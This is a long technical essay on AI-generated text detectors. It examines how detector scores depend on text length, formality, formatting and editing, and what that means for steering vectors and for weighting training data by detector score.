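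They also trained a classifier on simple features of the text alone, to measure how much those features could explain. The features were counts of things like dashes, bold type, formal connectives, casual hedges and stock phrases, plus the logarithm of the text's length. The classifier's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. The full detector was better by 13 to 24 points on the first and 9 to 12 on the second.

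Vishnyakov and Gaintseva conclude that the vectors capture a good deal beyond surface style. That is likely, but the gap only shows that the vectors carry information missing from this list of features. A longer list, with British spellings for example, might narrow the gap. It is also unclear from this result how much of the simple classifier's success came from length.

The vectors seem to detect text from chat models better than machine text in general. All the machine text used to train the standard SV-Detect vectors came from chat models. On RAID, a benchmark that includes base models, these vectors were competitive for chat models but weak for base models, which fits the pattern that Anand and colleagues found in commercial detectors.

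In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) apply sparse autoencoders to the activations of Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable property. Theirs had about 16,000 features per layer, and only 1% to 2% of them contributed much to detection.

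The team interpreted the features by reading texts that strongly activated them. They also steered the model by adding one feature's direction at a time as it wrote, and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed. The most robust features corresponded to excessive complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. Human writing can have all of these stylistic properties. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because an existing catalogue links the complexity feature to mathematical expressions and the assertiveness feature to diabetes.

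Some features respond to superficial properties of the text. One that picks out text from GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models is very sensitive to sentence length. The human texts in the dataset often have a space before a comma, probably left over from processing, whereas GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text. Kuznetsov and colleagues found little overlap between the features most sensitive to such quirks and the ones that mattered most for detection, which suggests that their classifier, which could choose its features, didn't rely much on the quirks. The score-weighted direction has no selection step, so it includes every feature that covaries with q, in proportion to the covariance.

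The best layer for a vector is also unclear. In SV-Detect, the signal was concentrated in the last few layers on one benchmark. On the other, it was spread out, with peaks in the first three layers and around the middle. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva associate the first three layers with surface vocabulary. Liang and Li got their best results in three Llama models by adding the vector at layer 4 of 16, layer 12 of 32 and layer 40 of 80. Building d at a single layer may capture mostly vocabulary at one depth and broader style at another, so developers will have to test several layers.

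### Controls for a direction

If a developer subtracts d and the detector's score falls, the first comparison should be with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer with the same strength. Any sufficiently large vector disturbs a model, and a detector such as Binoculars scores gibberish as human, so random vectors may lower the score too. If they lower it just as much, the particular direction of d contributed nothing to the drop.

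If d were no better than a random vector, it would still beat all eight random vectors one time in nine, or 11% of the time. With nineteen random vectors, that would fall to 5%. A developer who tries d at ten layers and reports the best result should do the same for each random vector.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control because most of them point in directions along which real texts hardly vary, so adding them may barely affect the model. A stricter control is to shuffle the detector scores among the texts and recompute d. Shuffling removes any real relation between score and text but leaves the activations unchanged, so the new vector contains only chance covariances, in directions along which texts do vary. These covariances tend to be small, so the developer should scale the shuffled vector to the same norm as d.

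Both signs are also worth testing. If d represents a scale from human-looking to machine-looking, adding it and subtracting it should move the output in opposite directions. Suppose adding a vector raises the measured property more than any of eight random vectors do, but subtracting it lowers the property no more than they do. That is some evidence that the vector pushes the output only one way, rather than representing a two-way scale. Cyberey and colleagues found a lopsided vector of this general kind when they used the difference in means on Qwen-7B. It represented femaleness reasonably well but gave some male-leaning sentences female scores.

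A third control removes a known artifact. If z is a vector of length 1 that points toward the artifact, the corrected direction is

d′ = d − (d·z)z

The developer could find a z for spelling by computing the difference in means between British and American versions of the same texts. If steering with d′ works as well as steering with d, spelling wasn't responsible for the effect.

This correction can leave much of the topic's influence in the vector. In the example with four texts, removing the travel component turns (1.6, 0.6) into (1.6, 0). But the travel texts are also more formal, so part of the 1.6 comes only from the detector scoring travel texts higher. A more thorough method subtracts each topic group's average score before building the vector. The averages are 0.8 for travel texts and 0.2 for the others, which leaves 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The covariances of these leftovers with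 the activations, divided by the same m(1 − m) as before, give (0.4, 0), so the formality component falls by three quarters.

Whether the correction should have removed that part of the vector depends on why the detector scored travel texts higher. The smaller vector is the right one if the detector was reacting to the subject, but if it was reacting to the formality, the correction removed most of what the developer wanted. A developer can't tell which from the four texts and would need formal and informal texts on the same subjects.

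A developer with some labelled texts can also compare d with the label-based difference in means. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Shuffled scores again provide a fairer baseline than random vectors, because vectors built from the same texts overlap more by chance. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so almost any overlap looks large by comparison.

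A high cosine between d and the label-based vector means that the detector's scoring has added little to the contrast between the labelled sets. The vector d may still share the label-based vector's artifacts, such as the British spellings. If the cosine is low, the developer can split d into a part along the label-based vector and a part at right angles to it, and steer with each separately. If the second part alone accounts for most of the change in the score, the steering works mostly through features that affect the detector's score but that the human and machine labels don't explain.

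## Why do detector scores select for text length?

A detector score can depend on a text's length for three reasons. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, some detectors add up evidence over the whole text, and trained detectors may have learned from human and machine texts of different lengths. A developer who keeps the lowest-scoring texts could therefore end up with mostly short or mostly long ones, depending on the detector.

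### Averages over few tokens

Many zero-shot detectors average some quantity over tokens, as log-perplexity does. Suppose each token of human text contributes a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the other tokens. The average over n tokens also has mean μ, but its standard deviation is σ/√n, which is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large for 50 tokens as for 500.

Now set a threshold that 1% of human texts with 500 tokens exceed. If the averages follow a normal distribution, this threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For texts with 50 tokens, the same threshold lies only 2.33 / 3.16 = 0.74 standard deviations above the mean, and 23% of them exceed it. In general,

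false-positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z·√(n/n₀))

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is 2.33 for a nominal rate of 1%, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *How Short Is Too Short?* gives this formula and shows that the tokens needn't be independent. It also holds if their dependence shrinks the effective number of tokens by the same factor at every length.

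Short texts are also overrepresented among the lowest scores. A cutoff that keeps the most human-looking 1% of the 500-token texts would keep 23% of the 50-token ones. If the pool has equal numbers of both, 96% of the texts kept would be short, even though people wrote all the texts in the pool and the two lengths have the same average score.

To test the formula, *How Short Is Too Short?* cut Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews to their first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. It set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens. Binoculars had the same average score for human text at every length, as the formula requires. Its false-positive rate at 10 tokens was 29.4%, compared with a predicted 36%. The fit was worse at 100 tokens, where the rate was 19.1% and the prediction was 12%. One possible cause is that news made up a third of the shorter human passages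 but only 2.5% of the 200-token ones.

By contrast, log-likelihood, which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, had a false-positive rate of only 1.0% at 10 tokens, because the average for human passages fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. It presumably fell because the model has almost no context for predicting the first few tokens of a text. This detector classifies unpredictable text as human, so it scores short passages as more human.

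Machine passages showed the same drop, from −3.00 to −5.35. The gap between the two lengths is far larger than the gap between human and machine text at either length. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 10-token machine passage scores as more human than a 200-token human passage about 94% of the time. Someone who pooled these passages and selected the ones that scored as most human would mostly get short passages.

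Scores of very short texts also say little about provenance. The correlation between log-likelihood and the true label was 0.37 at 200 tokens and 0.04 at 10. *How Short Is Too Short?* estimates the minimum length for a given error rate as

n = (1/ρ) · ((z₁σ_H + z₂σ_M) / (μ_M − μ_H))²

Here μ_M and μ_H are the average token scores of machine and human text, σ_M and σ_H are the standard deviations of those scores, and ρ is the share of tokens that count as independent. The allowed false-positive rate determines z₁, and the desired true-positive rate determines z₂. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two means, so halving the gap quadruples the length.

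According to the formula, log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text with 5% false positives. This estimate extrapolates from 200 tokens and assumes that the means stay constant, but they changed between 10 and 200 tokens. None of the three detectors in the study reached 80% at any length tested. Binoculars did best, catching 59% at 200 tokens.

Methods that don't use token probabilities can have the same problem. ZipPy, for example, measures how well a text compresses together with a sample of AI writing. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark of detector bias, notes that ZipPy's estimates are less reliable for short texts because they contain fewer repeated tokens.

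### Evidence that adds up

A detector that adds up evidence token by token gives its extreme scores to long texts. Suppose each token of a machine text adds 0.02 on average to the log-odds that a machine wrote it, and each token of a human text subtracts 0.02 on average. Starting from even odds, a typical machine text reaches log-odds of 1 after 50 tokens, so q is 0.73. After 500 tokens, the log-odds are 10 and q is 0.99995. For a typical human text, q is 0.27 after 50 tokens and 0.00005 after 500.

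A probability should depend on length in this way, because a longer text provides more evidence, but this causes a problem when q is used as a training weight. With weights of 1 − q, the short human text counts 73% as much as the long one. With the exponent of 7.5 from Drayson and colleagues' experiment, the long text counts about ten times as much as the short one.

Fast-DetectGPT measures how far a text's total log-probability exceeds the average for sampled alternatives, then divides that difference by a standard deviation. For machine text of n tokens, the difference grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation in proportion to √n, so the score grows in proportion to √n. A machine text that scores 3 at 500 tokens would score about 0.95 at 50. Human text should score near 0, with about the same spread, at every length. Shortening texts should therefore lower the true-positive rate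 without changing the false-positive rate.

Shill and Nandi (2026) observed this pattern in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They set thresholds for 1% false positives on complete human documents from RAID, then cut a fifth of their sources to 50, 100 and 200 words. They shortened both human and machine documents to avoid comparing short texts with long ones. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's true-positive rate fell from 0.72 to 0.32, while its false-positive rate stayed at 0.01.

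Binoculars was stable at every length in the same experiment. This is hard to reconcile with *How Short Is Too Short?*, where its false-positive rate at 50 tokens was 16.7%. The two studies used different sources and thresholds, and 50 words is somewhat more text than 50 tokens, but none of these differences obviously explains the disagreement.

A third study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), found a moderate effect in Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, most of them 120 to 320 words long. Ozaman ran Binoculars with three pairs of models, using thresholds from full-length text. Cutting the human passages to 50 words raised the false-positive rates from 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.0% to 3.0%, 4.3% and 4.8%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell or stayed the same with three of five models and rose to 2.8% and 3.6% with the other two. There were 394 short passages, so one percentage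 point is about four texts. Binoculars scores probably do shift on short texts, but how much is unsettled.

Human and machine writing are also harder to tell apart in short texts, whatever the threshold. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, cut essays of about 300 words down to as few as 50, always at the end of a sentence. They tested two zero-shot detectors (DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT) and two trained ones (Ghostbuster and a RoBERTa classifier). AUROC and the true-positive rate at 5% false positives fell for all four, most for Ghostbuster and least for RoBERTa. Because the false-positive rate is fixed in advance, this test measures lost separation and can't detect drift. The essays counted as human included some that a language model had improved or rewritten, which made the task harder at every length.

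### Length as a learned clue

A trained detector can learn to use length itself as a cue. Ozaman also fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the Kazakh texts. The machine texts had a median length of 153 words, compared with 175 for the human texts, and 18.5% of them had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human texts. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of such passages cut to 50 words.

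Two further results suggest that length in the training data was partly responsible. Ozaman added training text from two models built for Kazakh, one of which wrote fewer than 120 words in 64.4% of its outputs. The detector then flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts, although the new texts may have differed in ways other than length. In a separate test with a variant of the detector, Ozaman shortened part of the human training text to match the machine text more closely, and false positives at 50 words fell from 26.9% to 13.2%. The detector didn't depend on length alone, since its AUROC was still 0.998 among passages of 120 to 220 words.

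Other collections would teach the opposite lesson. Without the length matching that Baidya and colleagues applied, their detector could have learned to treat long answers as machine-written, and someone who selected for a low q would get short ones. Human texts were longer on average in all three benchmarks that Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined:

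| Benchmark | Human texts, average words | Machine texts, average words |
|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 695 | 575 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 |
| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 |

Pudasaini and colleagues also found that, among both human and machine texts, the ones a trained detector misclassified were shorter on average. The detector was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 30 features of the COLING texts and applied it to 10,000 test texts. Human texts averaged 221 words when wrongly flagged and 421 when correctly classified. Machine texts averaged 177 words when missed and 243 when detected.

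These averages exaggerate the difference for a typical text. The medians for the two groups of human texts were 171 and 212 words, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap in the means. The groups also differed in formatting, with a median of one paragraph for the flagged texts and 17 for the others. The detector flagged about 74% of the human test texts, so it is a poor guide to how a good detector behaves. The comparison is still useful because its short texts were written at that length. In the truncation experiments, a short text is usually the beginning of a longer one, and the first 50 words of an article are not much like a 50-word message.

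The clearest case of a trained detector that favours long text is RADAR, which its developers trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. Shill and Nandi found that at 50 words its true-positive rate rose from 0.24 to 0.74. The higher rate doesn't show better detection, because RADAR also flagged 61% of the human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. By the study's sampling plan, the 61% figure rests on fewer than 300 human texts, but an increase that large is far beyond chance. The cause is unknown. A developer who used RADAR's scores to select human-looking text would discard short human texts first.

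### Four groups of texts

A small example shows what happens to the training data and to a steering direction. Suppose a pool consists of four equally large groups, and the detector scores short human texts too high:

| Group | Score q | Weight 1 − q | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, long | 0.1 | 0.9 | 60.0% |
| Human, short | 0.6 | 0.4 | 26.7% |
| Machine, long | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.7% |
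| Machine, short | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.7% |

The human share rises from 50% to 87%, as the developer intended. The long share rises from 50% to 67%, which nobody asked for.

The detector in this example has an AUROC of 1, because every machine text scores higher than every human text. A filter with its threshold at 0.75 would keep all the human texts and nothing else, so the balance of lengths wouldn't change. At the common default of 0.5, the filter would keep only the long human texts, even though the detector's AUROC is the same.

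For the steering direction, suppose each text's activation has a provenance coordinate, which is +1 for machine text and −1 for human text, and a length coordinate, which is +1 for long text and −1 for short text. Weighting the texts by q gives averages of 0.44 for provenance and −0.20 for length. Weighting them by 1 − q gives −0.73 and 0.33. The score-weighted direction is the difference, (1.17, −0.53), whereas the true labels would give (2, 0).

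Subtracting this vector should make the model's writing both more human and longer. If the developer then asked readers which version they preferred, the developer could mistake a preference for detailed answers for a preference for human style.

### What do length controls cost?

Applying some common controls to the four groups gives these results:

| Treatment | Human share | Long share | Direction (provenance, length) |
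|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 87% | 67% | (1.17, −0.53) |
| Cut long texts to short excerpts | 80% | 50% | (0.80, 0) |
| Subtract the average effect of length | 85% | 51% | (1.14, −0.03) |
| Give short texts the average score of long ones | 70% | 50% | (0.80, 0) |
| Drop short texts | 90% | 100% | (1.60, 0) |

The size of the first component matters little because a developer can rescale the vector. Weighting is harder to correct because every control that restores the balance of lengths also admits more machine-generated text.

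**Equal-length excerpts.** The table assumes that an excerpt from a long text scores like any other short text. Scoring excerpts of equal length removes the effect of length from the scores, but it discards the evidence in the rest of each longer text. If the shortest text the developer keeps is 50 words long, the detector scores only 50 words of every text and is no more accurate on long texts than on 50-word ones.

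Cutting each text into windows and averaging their scores may recover the lost evidence, but it also makes the spread of scores depend on length again, because longer texts have more windows. If window scores are independent, the average of ten windows has a standard deviation about 3.2 times smaller than a single window's, so short texts again get most of the highest and lowest scores. The developer should use the same number of windows for every text.

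Matching human and machine texts by length before training a detector prevents it from learning length as a clue. This may discard few texts, since the totals Baidya and colleagues report suggest they lost only about 1% of the answers in their ChatGPT collection. But matching does not reduce the larger variance of short texts, and in Ozaman's experiment, partial matching removed only about half of the false positives at 50 words.

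A developer who can't change a detector's training data can instead compare texts of similar length. When ranking several outputs for one prompt, for example, the developer could compare q only between outputs whose word counts are within 20% of each other. An unusually long or short output may then have nothing to be compared with.

**Thresholds by length.** Another control sets a separate threshold for each range of lengths. *How Short Is Too Short?* sorts human texts into ranges and computes for each new text

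p = (1 + number of human texts in the range that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of human texts in the range. It flags texts with a p of 0.05 or less. Over 300 random splits of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector and length.

Setting a separate threshold for each length range requires a lot of human text. To target a 1% false-positive rate, each range needs at least 99 human texts. In a simulation with 100, the actual rate varied between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 1,000, it was usually between 0.5% and 1.8%. The ranges also have to be narrow. When one range covered 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at the short end and 1.4% at the long end.

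A filter with the same false-positive rate at every length can still miss more machine text in short passages. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages with 200 tokens but only 10.5% of those with 10. Suppose half of a pool is machine-written at each length. After filtering, machine text would make up about 30% of the 200-token passages and 49% of the 10-token ones, even though the filter would keep similar shares of the human text at both lengths.

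Ozaman's results show the same trade-off. At 50 words, length-specific thresholds lowered the false-positive rate from 3.6% to 1.3%, but the true-positive rate fell from 94.2% to 67.3%. These figures are for the detector trained with partly matched lengths. A version trained without that matching had a similar false-positive rate, 1.5%, and caught 79.4% of the machine excerpts, so most of the reduction in false positives came from the thresholds.

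**Regressing length out of the score** means estimating how q changes with length and subtracting the predicted part. In the four groups, long texts average 0.5 and short ones 0.75, so the developer adds 0.125 to every long score and subtracts 0.125 from every short one. This raises long machine texts to 1.025, which the developer caps at 1. The cap causes the small remainder in the table.

The regression works so well here because long texts are equally common in the human and machine groups. Suppose instead that 80% of machine texts are long, 80% of human texts are short, and a perfect detector gives every machine text 0.9 and every human text 0.1. Long texts then average 0.74, because most of them are machine-written. A long machine text scores 0.40 above the average of the whole pool, but only 0.16 above the average for long texts. Overall, the regression removes 36% of the covariance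 between score and provenance, even though this detector has no length artifact.

Estimating the length effect from human texts alone avoids this loss, but it can overcorrect if length affects the scores of machine texts differently. In the original four groups, length affects only the scores of human texts, so subtracting the human effect from every score would make the length component of the direction positive. A regression also removes only the change in the average score. The scores of short texts would still be more spread out, so a developer would also have to rescale the scores within each range of lengths.

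A detector can abstain from scoring texts that are too short. The rule in *How Short Is Too Short?* estimates the true-positive rate for each length range and abstains if even the upper end of the confidence interval is below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, it abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, it allowed scores only from Binoculars at 200 tokens.

A teacher can accept "not enough text" as a detector's answer, but a training procedure still has to give each short text some weight. Dropping all short texts gives the highest share of human-written texts in the table but leaves the training set with no short texts. Giving them an average score keeps them all, including the machine-written ones. The better choice depends on whether the model needs to learn from short texts, for instance because it will answer brief messages.

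For weighting, a sensible default is to compare scores only within narrow ranges of length and give each range the same total weight it had before, which keeps the distribution of lengths unchanged. Scores for the shortest texts will still be mostly noise, so their weights should be nearly equal. For a steering direction, excerpts of equal length are simpler, because the developer usually needs only a few thousand texts and can discard the short ones.

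### When should length stay?

Length can be a real part of how a model writes. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) studied Llama-7B before and after two kinds of training. The first taught it to imitate example answers. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewarded answers that a model of human preferences rated highly. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the original model answered in six words. The version trained with RLHF used 85 words and added advice on watering and sunlight.

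The longer answers were easier to detect. On instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.68 for the original model, 0.80 after imitation and 0.91 after RLHF. GPTZero's rose from 0.59 to 0.81. Both detectors generally did better on longer outputs, and GPTZero was more sensitive to length.

It's unclear how much of the increase is due to length. The human texts for this task were biomedical answers by experts, so the detectors may also have reacted to the subject. On technical questions, where many answers contained code, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after RLHF. With 100 texts per class, that fall is only about twice the standard error, but there is no sign of an increase.

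Xu and Zubiaga also report that RLHF made the text more repetitive, citing a fall in the share of distinct word sequences from 0.42 to 0.18. That share tends to fall as texts get longer, since common phrases recur, so a lower share can reflect length rather than a more repetitive style. Comparing texts of equal length would separate the two effects.

Whether to remove length from detector scores depends on why the human and model texts differ in length. In the Kazakh collection, the prompts asked for about 150, 200 or 250 words, and the human passages were spans that Ozaman cut from published pages. Neither length reflects how much people or models choose to write, so it makes sense to remove the difference. If people and a chatbot answered the same questions without a word limit and the chatbot wrote three times as much, wordiness would be part of its style, and removing length from the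 scores would remove some of what the developer wanted to change.

A developer who wants shorter answers can ask for them or reward them directly. Relying on q for this is risky because some detectors favour short texts and others favour long ones. If the developer controls length separately, they can use detector scores to compare texts of similar length, so that the scores reflect other differences. Those differences can be large. In the study by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged far more of the post-trained models' texts than of the base models', even though all of them were close in length to the human originals.

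## What else does the choice of detector bring in?

A detector's developers choose the texts a trained detector learns from, or the language models that supply a zero-shot detector's probabilities. They also decide how to convert the raw output into q and where to put the threshold. These choices affect any model trained on the detector's scores, but someone who weights a training set by q usually doesn't know what they were.

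AUROC doesn't reveal which kinds of human text a detector favours. Suppose half of the human texts in a test are formal and half are casual. The overall AUROC is then the average of the two halves' AUROCs, because a random human text is equally likely to come from either half. Detector A might reach 0.85 on formal texts and 0.99 on casual ones, and detector B the reverse. Both have an overall AUROC of 0.92, but weighting by A favours casual writers and weighting by B favours formal ones. Even two detectors with an AUROC of 1 can rank the human texts in opposite orders, since AUROC depends only on how human texts rank against AI texts.

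### What detectors learn from their training texts

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), Xia, Stańczak and Roth trained a separate detector for every combination of seven language models, six ways of prompting them and four kinds of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their own training data and much worse on other kinds. The researchers then checked whether changes in 80 linguistic features could explain the drops in accuracy. In some settings, a feature such as use of the passive voice correlated with accuracy at above 0.7, but no feature explained the drops in every setting. The second finding is safer, because with so many features and settings, some high correlations would occur by chance. It suggests that detectors rely on different features depending on their training.

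Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested one such feature in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. In three benchmark collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most machine texts were a single block. In one collection, checking only for a double space correctly identifies whether a human or a machine wrote the text 99% of the time.

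They tested whether detectors use this kind of formatting by giving machine-written abstracts the line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes typical of the human ones, without changing any words. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the typical machine style. They ran three public detectors, none of which had been trained on these collections. For the RoBERTa detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the human formatting changed the verdict on 42% to 58% of the machine abstracts it had flagged, after subtracting the placebo's effect. That detector's average score over all the machine abstracts fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The average fell by 0.12 to 0.14 for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and barely changed for RADAR.

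The HC3 detector initially caught fewer than half of these abstracts, so the percentages describe a minority of the texts. But a fourth collection supports the finding. Only its machine texts had the line breaks, and giving machine texts the human formatting raised the detector's average score by 0.17.

Weighting by this detector would therefore favour documents with hard line breaks, whoever wrote them. A developer can remove this difference by giving all texts the same spacing before scoring them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed such formatting differences before training their own detectors. On collections without the artifact, this raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally, from 0.33 to 0.65.

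Developers can also inspect an open detector. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) turned a model's activations into features and had a language model describe each one. They kept only the features whose descriptions accurately predicted which texts activate them. Using such features from Gemma-2-2B before any detector training, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 on familiar text and 0.953 on a separate test. A detector made by fine-tuning the same model scored 0.998 and 0.856, so choosing by results on familiar text would have favored the detector that did worse on the separate test.

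### Formal prose and the typicality account

The most striking errors are on careful writing by native speakers. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, fine-tuned ELECTRA, a relative of RoBERTa, as a detector and ran it on 600 formal student essays. The median essay had a score q of 0.995, while machine text generated at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common, scored around 0.105. Weighting by 1 − q would give the machine text 179 times the influence of the median essay.

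Smirnov blames an "inherited typicality axis", a direction in the model's activations that orders texts by how predictable they are. The axis exists before anyone trains the model to detect machine text, and fine-tuning mostly amplifies it. Fluent formal prose is predictable, so it falls on the machine side of the axis.

Several experiments support this:

- A simple classifier on the untrained detector's activations had an AUROC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.831 after full fine-tuning.
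- When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on their position along the axis, AUROC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On familiar news text it stayed at 0.99, so the detector had learned more than typicality, but the rest didn't transfer.
- Raising the sampling temperature turned 86 of 100 flagged machine texts into "human" ones.
- Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native writers raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21.

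The account also explains a difference between zero-shot detectors. Log-rank measures predictability without a baseline, using how high each word ranks in a model's list of likely next words, while Fast-DetectGPT compares each text with alternatives. Smirnov found that a random formal human text scored as more machine-like than a random informal one 90.7% of the time with log-rank, but only 32.8% of the time with Fast-DetectGPT. Binoculars was close to neutral, at 45.4%. A steering direction built from human texts would therefore tend to point toward formal writing if the scores came from log-rank and toward informal writing if they came from Fast-DetectGPT. Subtracting the direction would tend to make the model's writing less formal in the first case and more formal in the second.

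Smirnov goes further and argues that a detector can't catch unfamiliar generators without flagging many formal human texts. Among 56 public detectors, those that generalized better treated formal writers worse, with a rank correlation of −0.85. But the analysis left out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, which can exaggerate a trade-off. No detector met Smirnov's criteria for being both fair and general, though one missed by less than 0.005. Pangram's results in tests by Desai and colleagues, which included no false positives on English text, are also hard to reconcile with Smirnov's general claim unless those texts included very little formal prose.

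The mechanism itself is more convincing, at least for many openly available detectors. Smirnov also found it in Chinese text and Python code.

How much text a filter flags depends heavily on the detector's threshold. The ELECTRA detector flagged 70% of the formal essays at its default threshold, 40% at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on reference texts, and 5.5% at a threshold that caught 90% of familiar machine text.

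### Following the bias into the training data

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of formal and casual essays, all by people, and the detector's scores give each formal essay a third of the weight of a casual one. The formal share of the training data falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the share starts at s, it becomes

s / (s + 3(1 − s))

so a pool with 20% formal essays would end up with only 7.7%.

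Even a moderate bias can produce such weights. With weights of 1 − q, scores of 0.70 for formal essays and 0.10 for casual ones would be enough. With the exponent of 7.5 from the experiment by Drayson and colleagues, the scores need only be 0.22 and 0.10. These two scores are far below any common threshold, so a report of the detector's false positives would not reveal the bias.

Filtering with a detector that favors informal text removes more of the writing of people who write formally. If academics and forum users contribute equally to the pool, 80% of the academics' texts and 20% of the forum users' are formal, and the filter keeps formal texts at a third of the rate of informal ones, the academics' share falls from 50% to 35%. The model then learns less from academics, including less of what they know, even though the detector has no information about anyone's job.

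### Are non-native writers still at a disadvantage?

The best-known finding about detector bias is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL English exam. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, Schnell reports. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and only two essays passed all seven.

The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). That comparison can't isolate the effect of language background, because the two groups also differed in age and task. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. Detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after their vocabulary was made to sound more native, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after theirs was simplified.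 The essays that all detectors had flagged also had unusually low perplexity, probably because of their limited vocabulary.

*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) judged the evidence for this finding insufficient to establish a bias, but called one plausible for detectors based on perplexity. In its own assessment, Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

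Schnell cautions that the 2023 figures may not apply to current systems, and Smirnov's results show the opposite pattern. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar machine text, an ELECTRA detector flagged about 0.1% of exam essays by learners of English and 8.0% of formal essays by native speakers. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. For texts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, the false-positive rate was 46.5% at the default threshold and zero at the adjusted one. Adjusting the threshold protects these writers when the detector is used as a filter, but not when its original scores are used to set weights.

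### Edited text

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of writers. They took 135,389 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service and compared each with the version that a professional editor returned. The author and content were the same in both. For the 104,752 pairs from before 2023, machine authorship is very unlikely, so they counted every flag as a false positive. These are the results for six of their 13 detectors:

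| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The range from 0% to 100% arises partly because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same threshold of 0.5. A different conversion could give log-rank a much lower rate without changing how it ranks the texts. The study also included no commercial detectors. Still, a developer who downloads a detector and uses it without adjusting it could easily get rates like these.

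The changes from original to edited version are more informative, because the threshold is the same for both. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE fewer. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. A developer who weighted by MAGE would favour authors who had paid for an editor. (Drayson and colleagues trained their detector on the collection from which the MAGE detector takes its name, so it may share this preference.)

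The shifts were very small for other detectors. Park and colleagues found shifts large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in the shifts.

Typicality also doesn't fully explain these results. If editing makes prose more predictable, scores should rise, as they did when Smirnov corrected grammar. Scores did rise for RoBERTa and most of the zero-shot detectors, but they fell for MAGE and RADAR, so at least some trained detectors must be responding to something other than typicality here.

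What counts as a detector error is less clear when a language model has edited human writing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on a set of 14,700 texts, built around human writing that a language model had polished to varying degrees. The detectors often flagged text that had been only minimally polished, especially speeches. This may suit someone who wants to exclude all machine-edited text, but anyone trying to keep human ideas and arguments would lose many of them over a few changed words.

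### Languages, subjects and generators

Detectors can also miss machine text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Binoculars with the Falcon pair caught only 15.1% of the machine text outside English. If machines wrote 25% of the pages in one of those languages, a filter with that detection rate and no false positives would lower the share only to 22%. A developer who filtered all languages this way could believe the whole dataset was clean when only the English part was.

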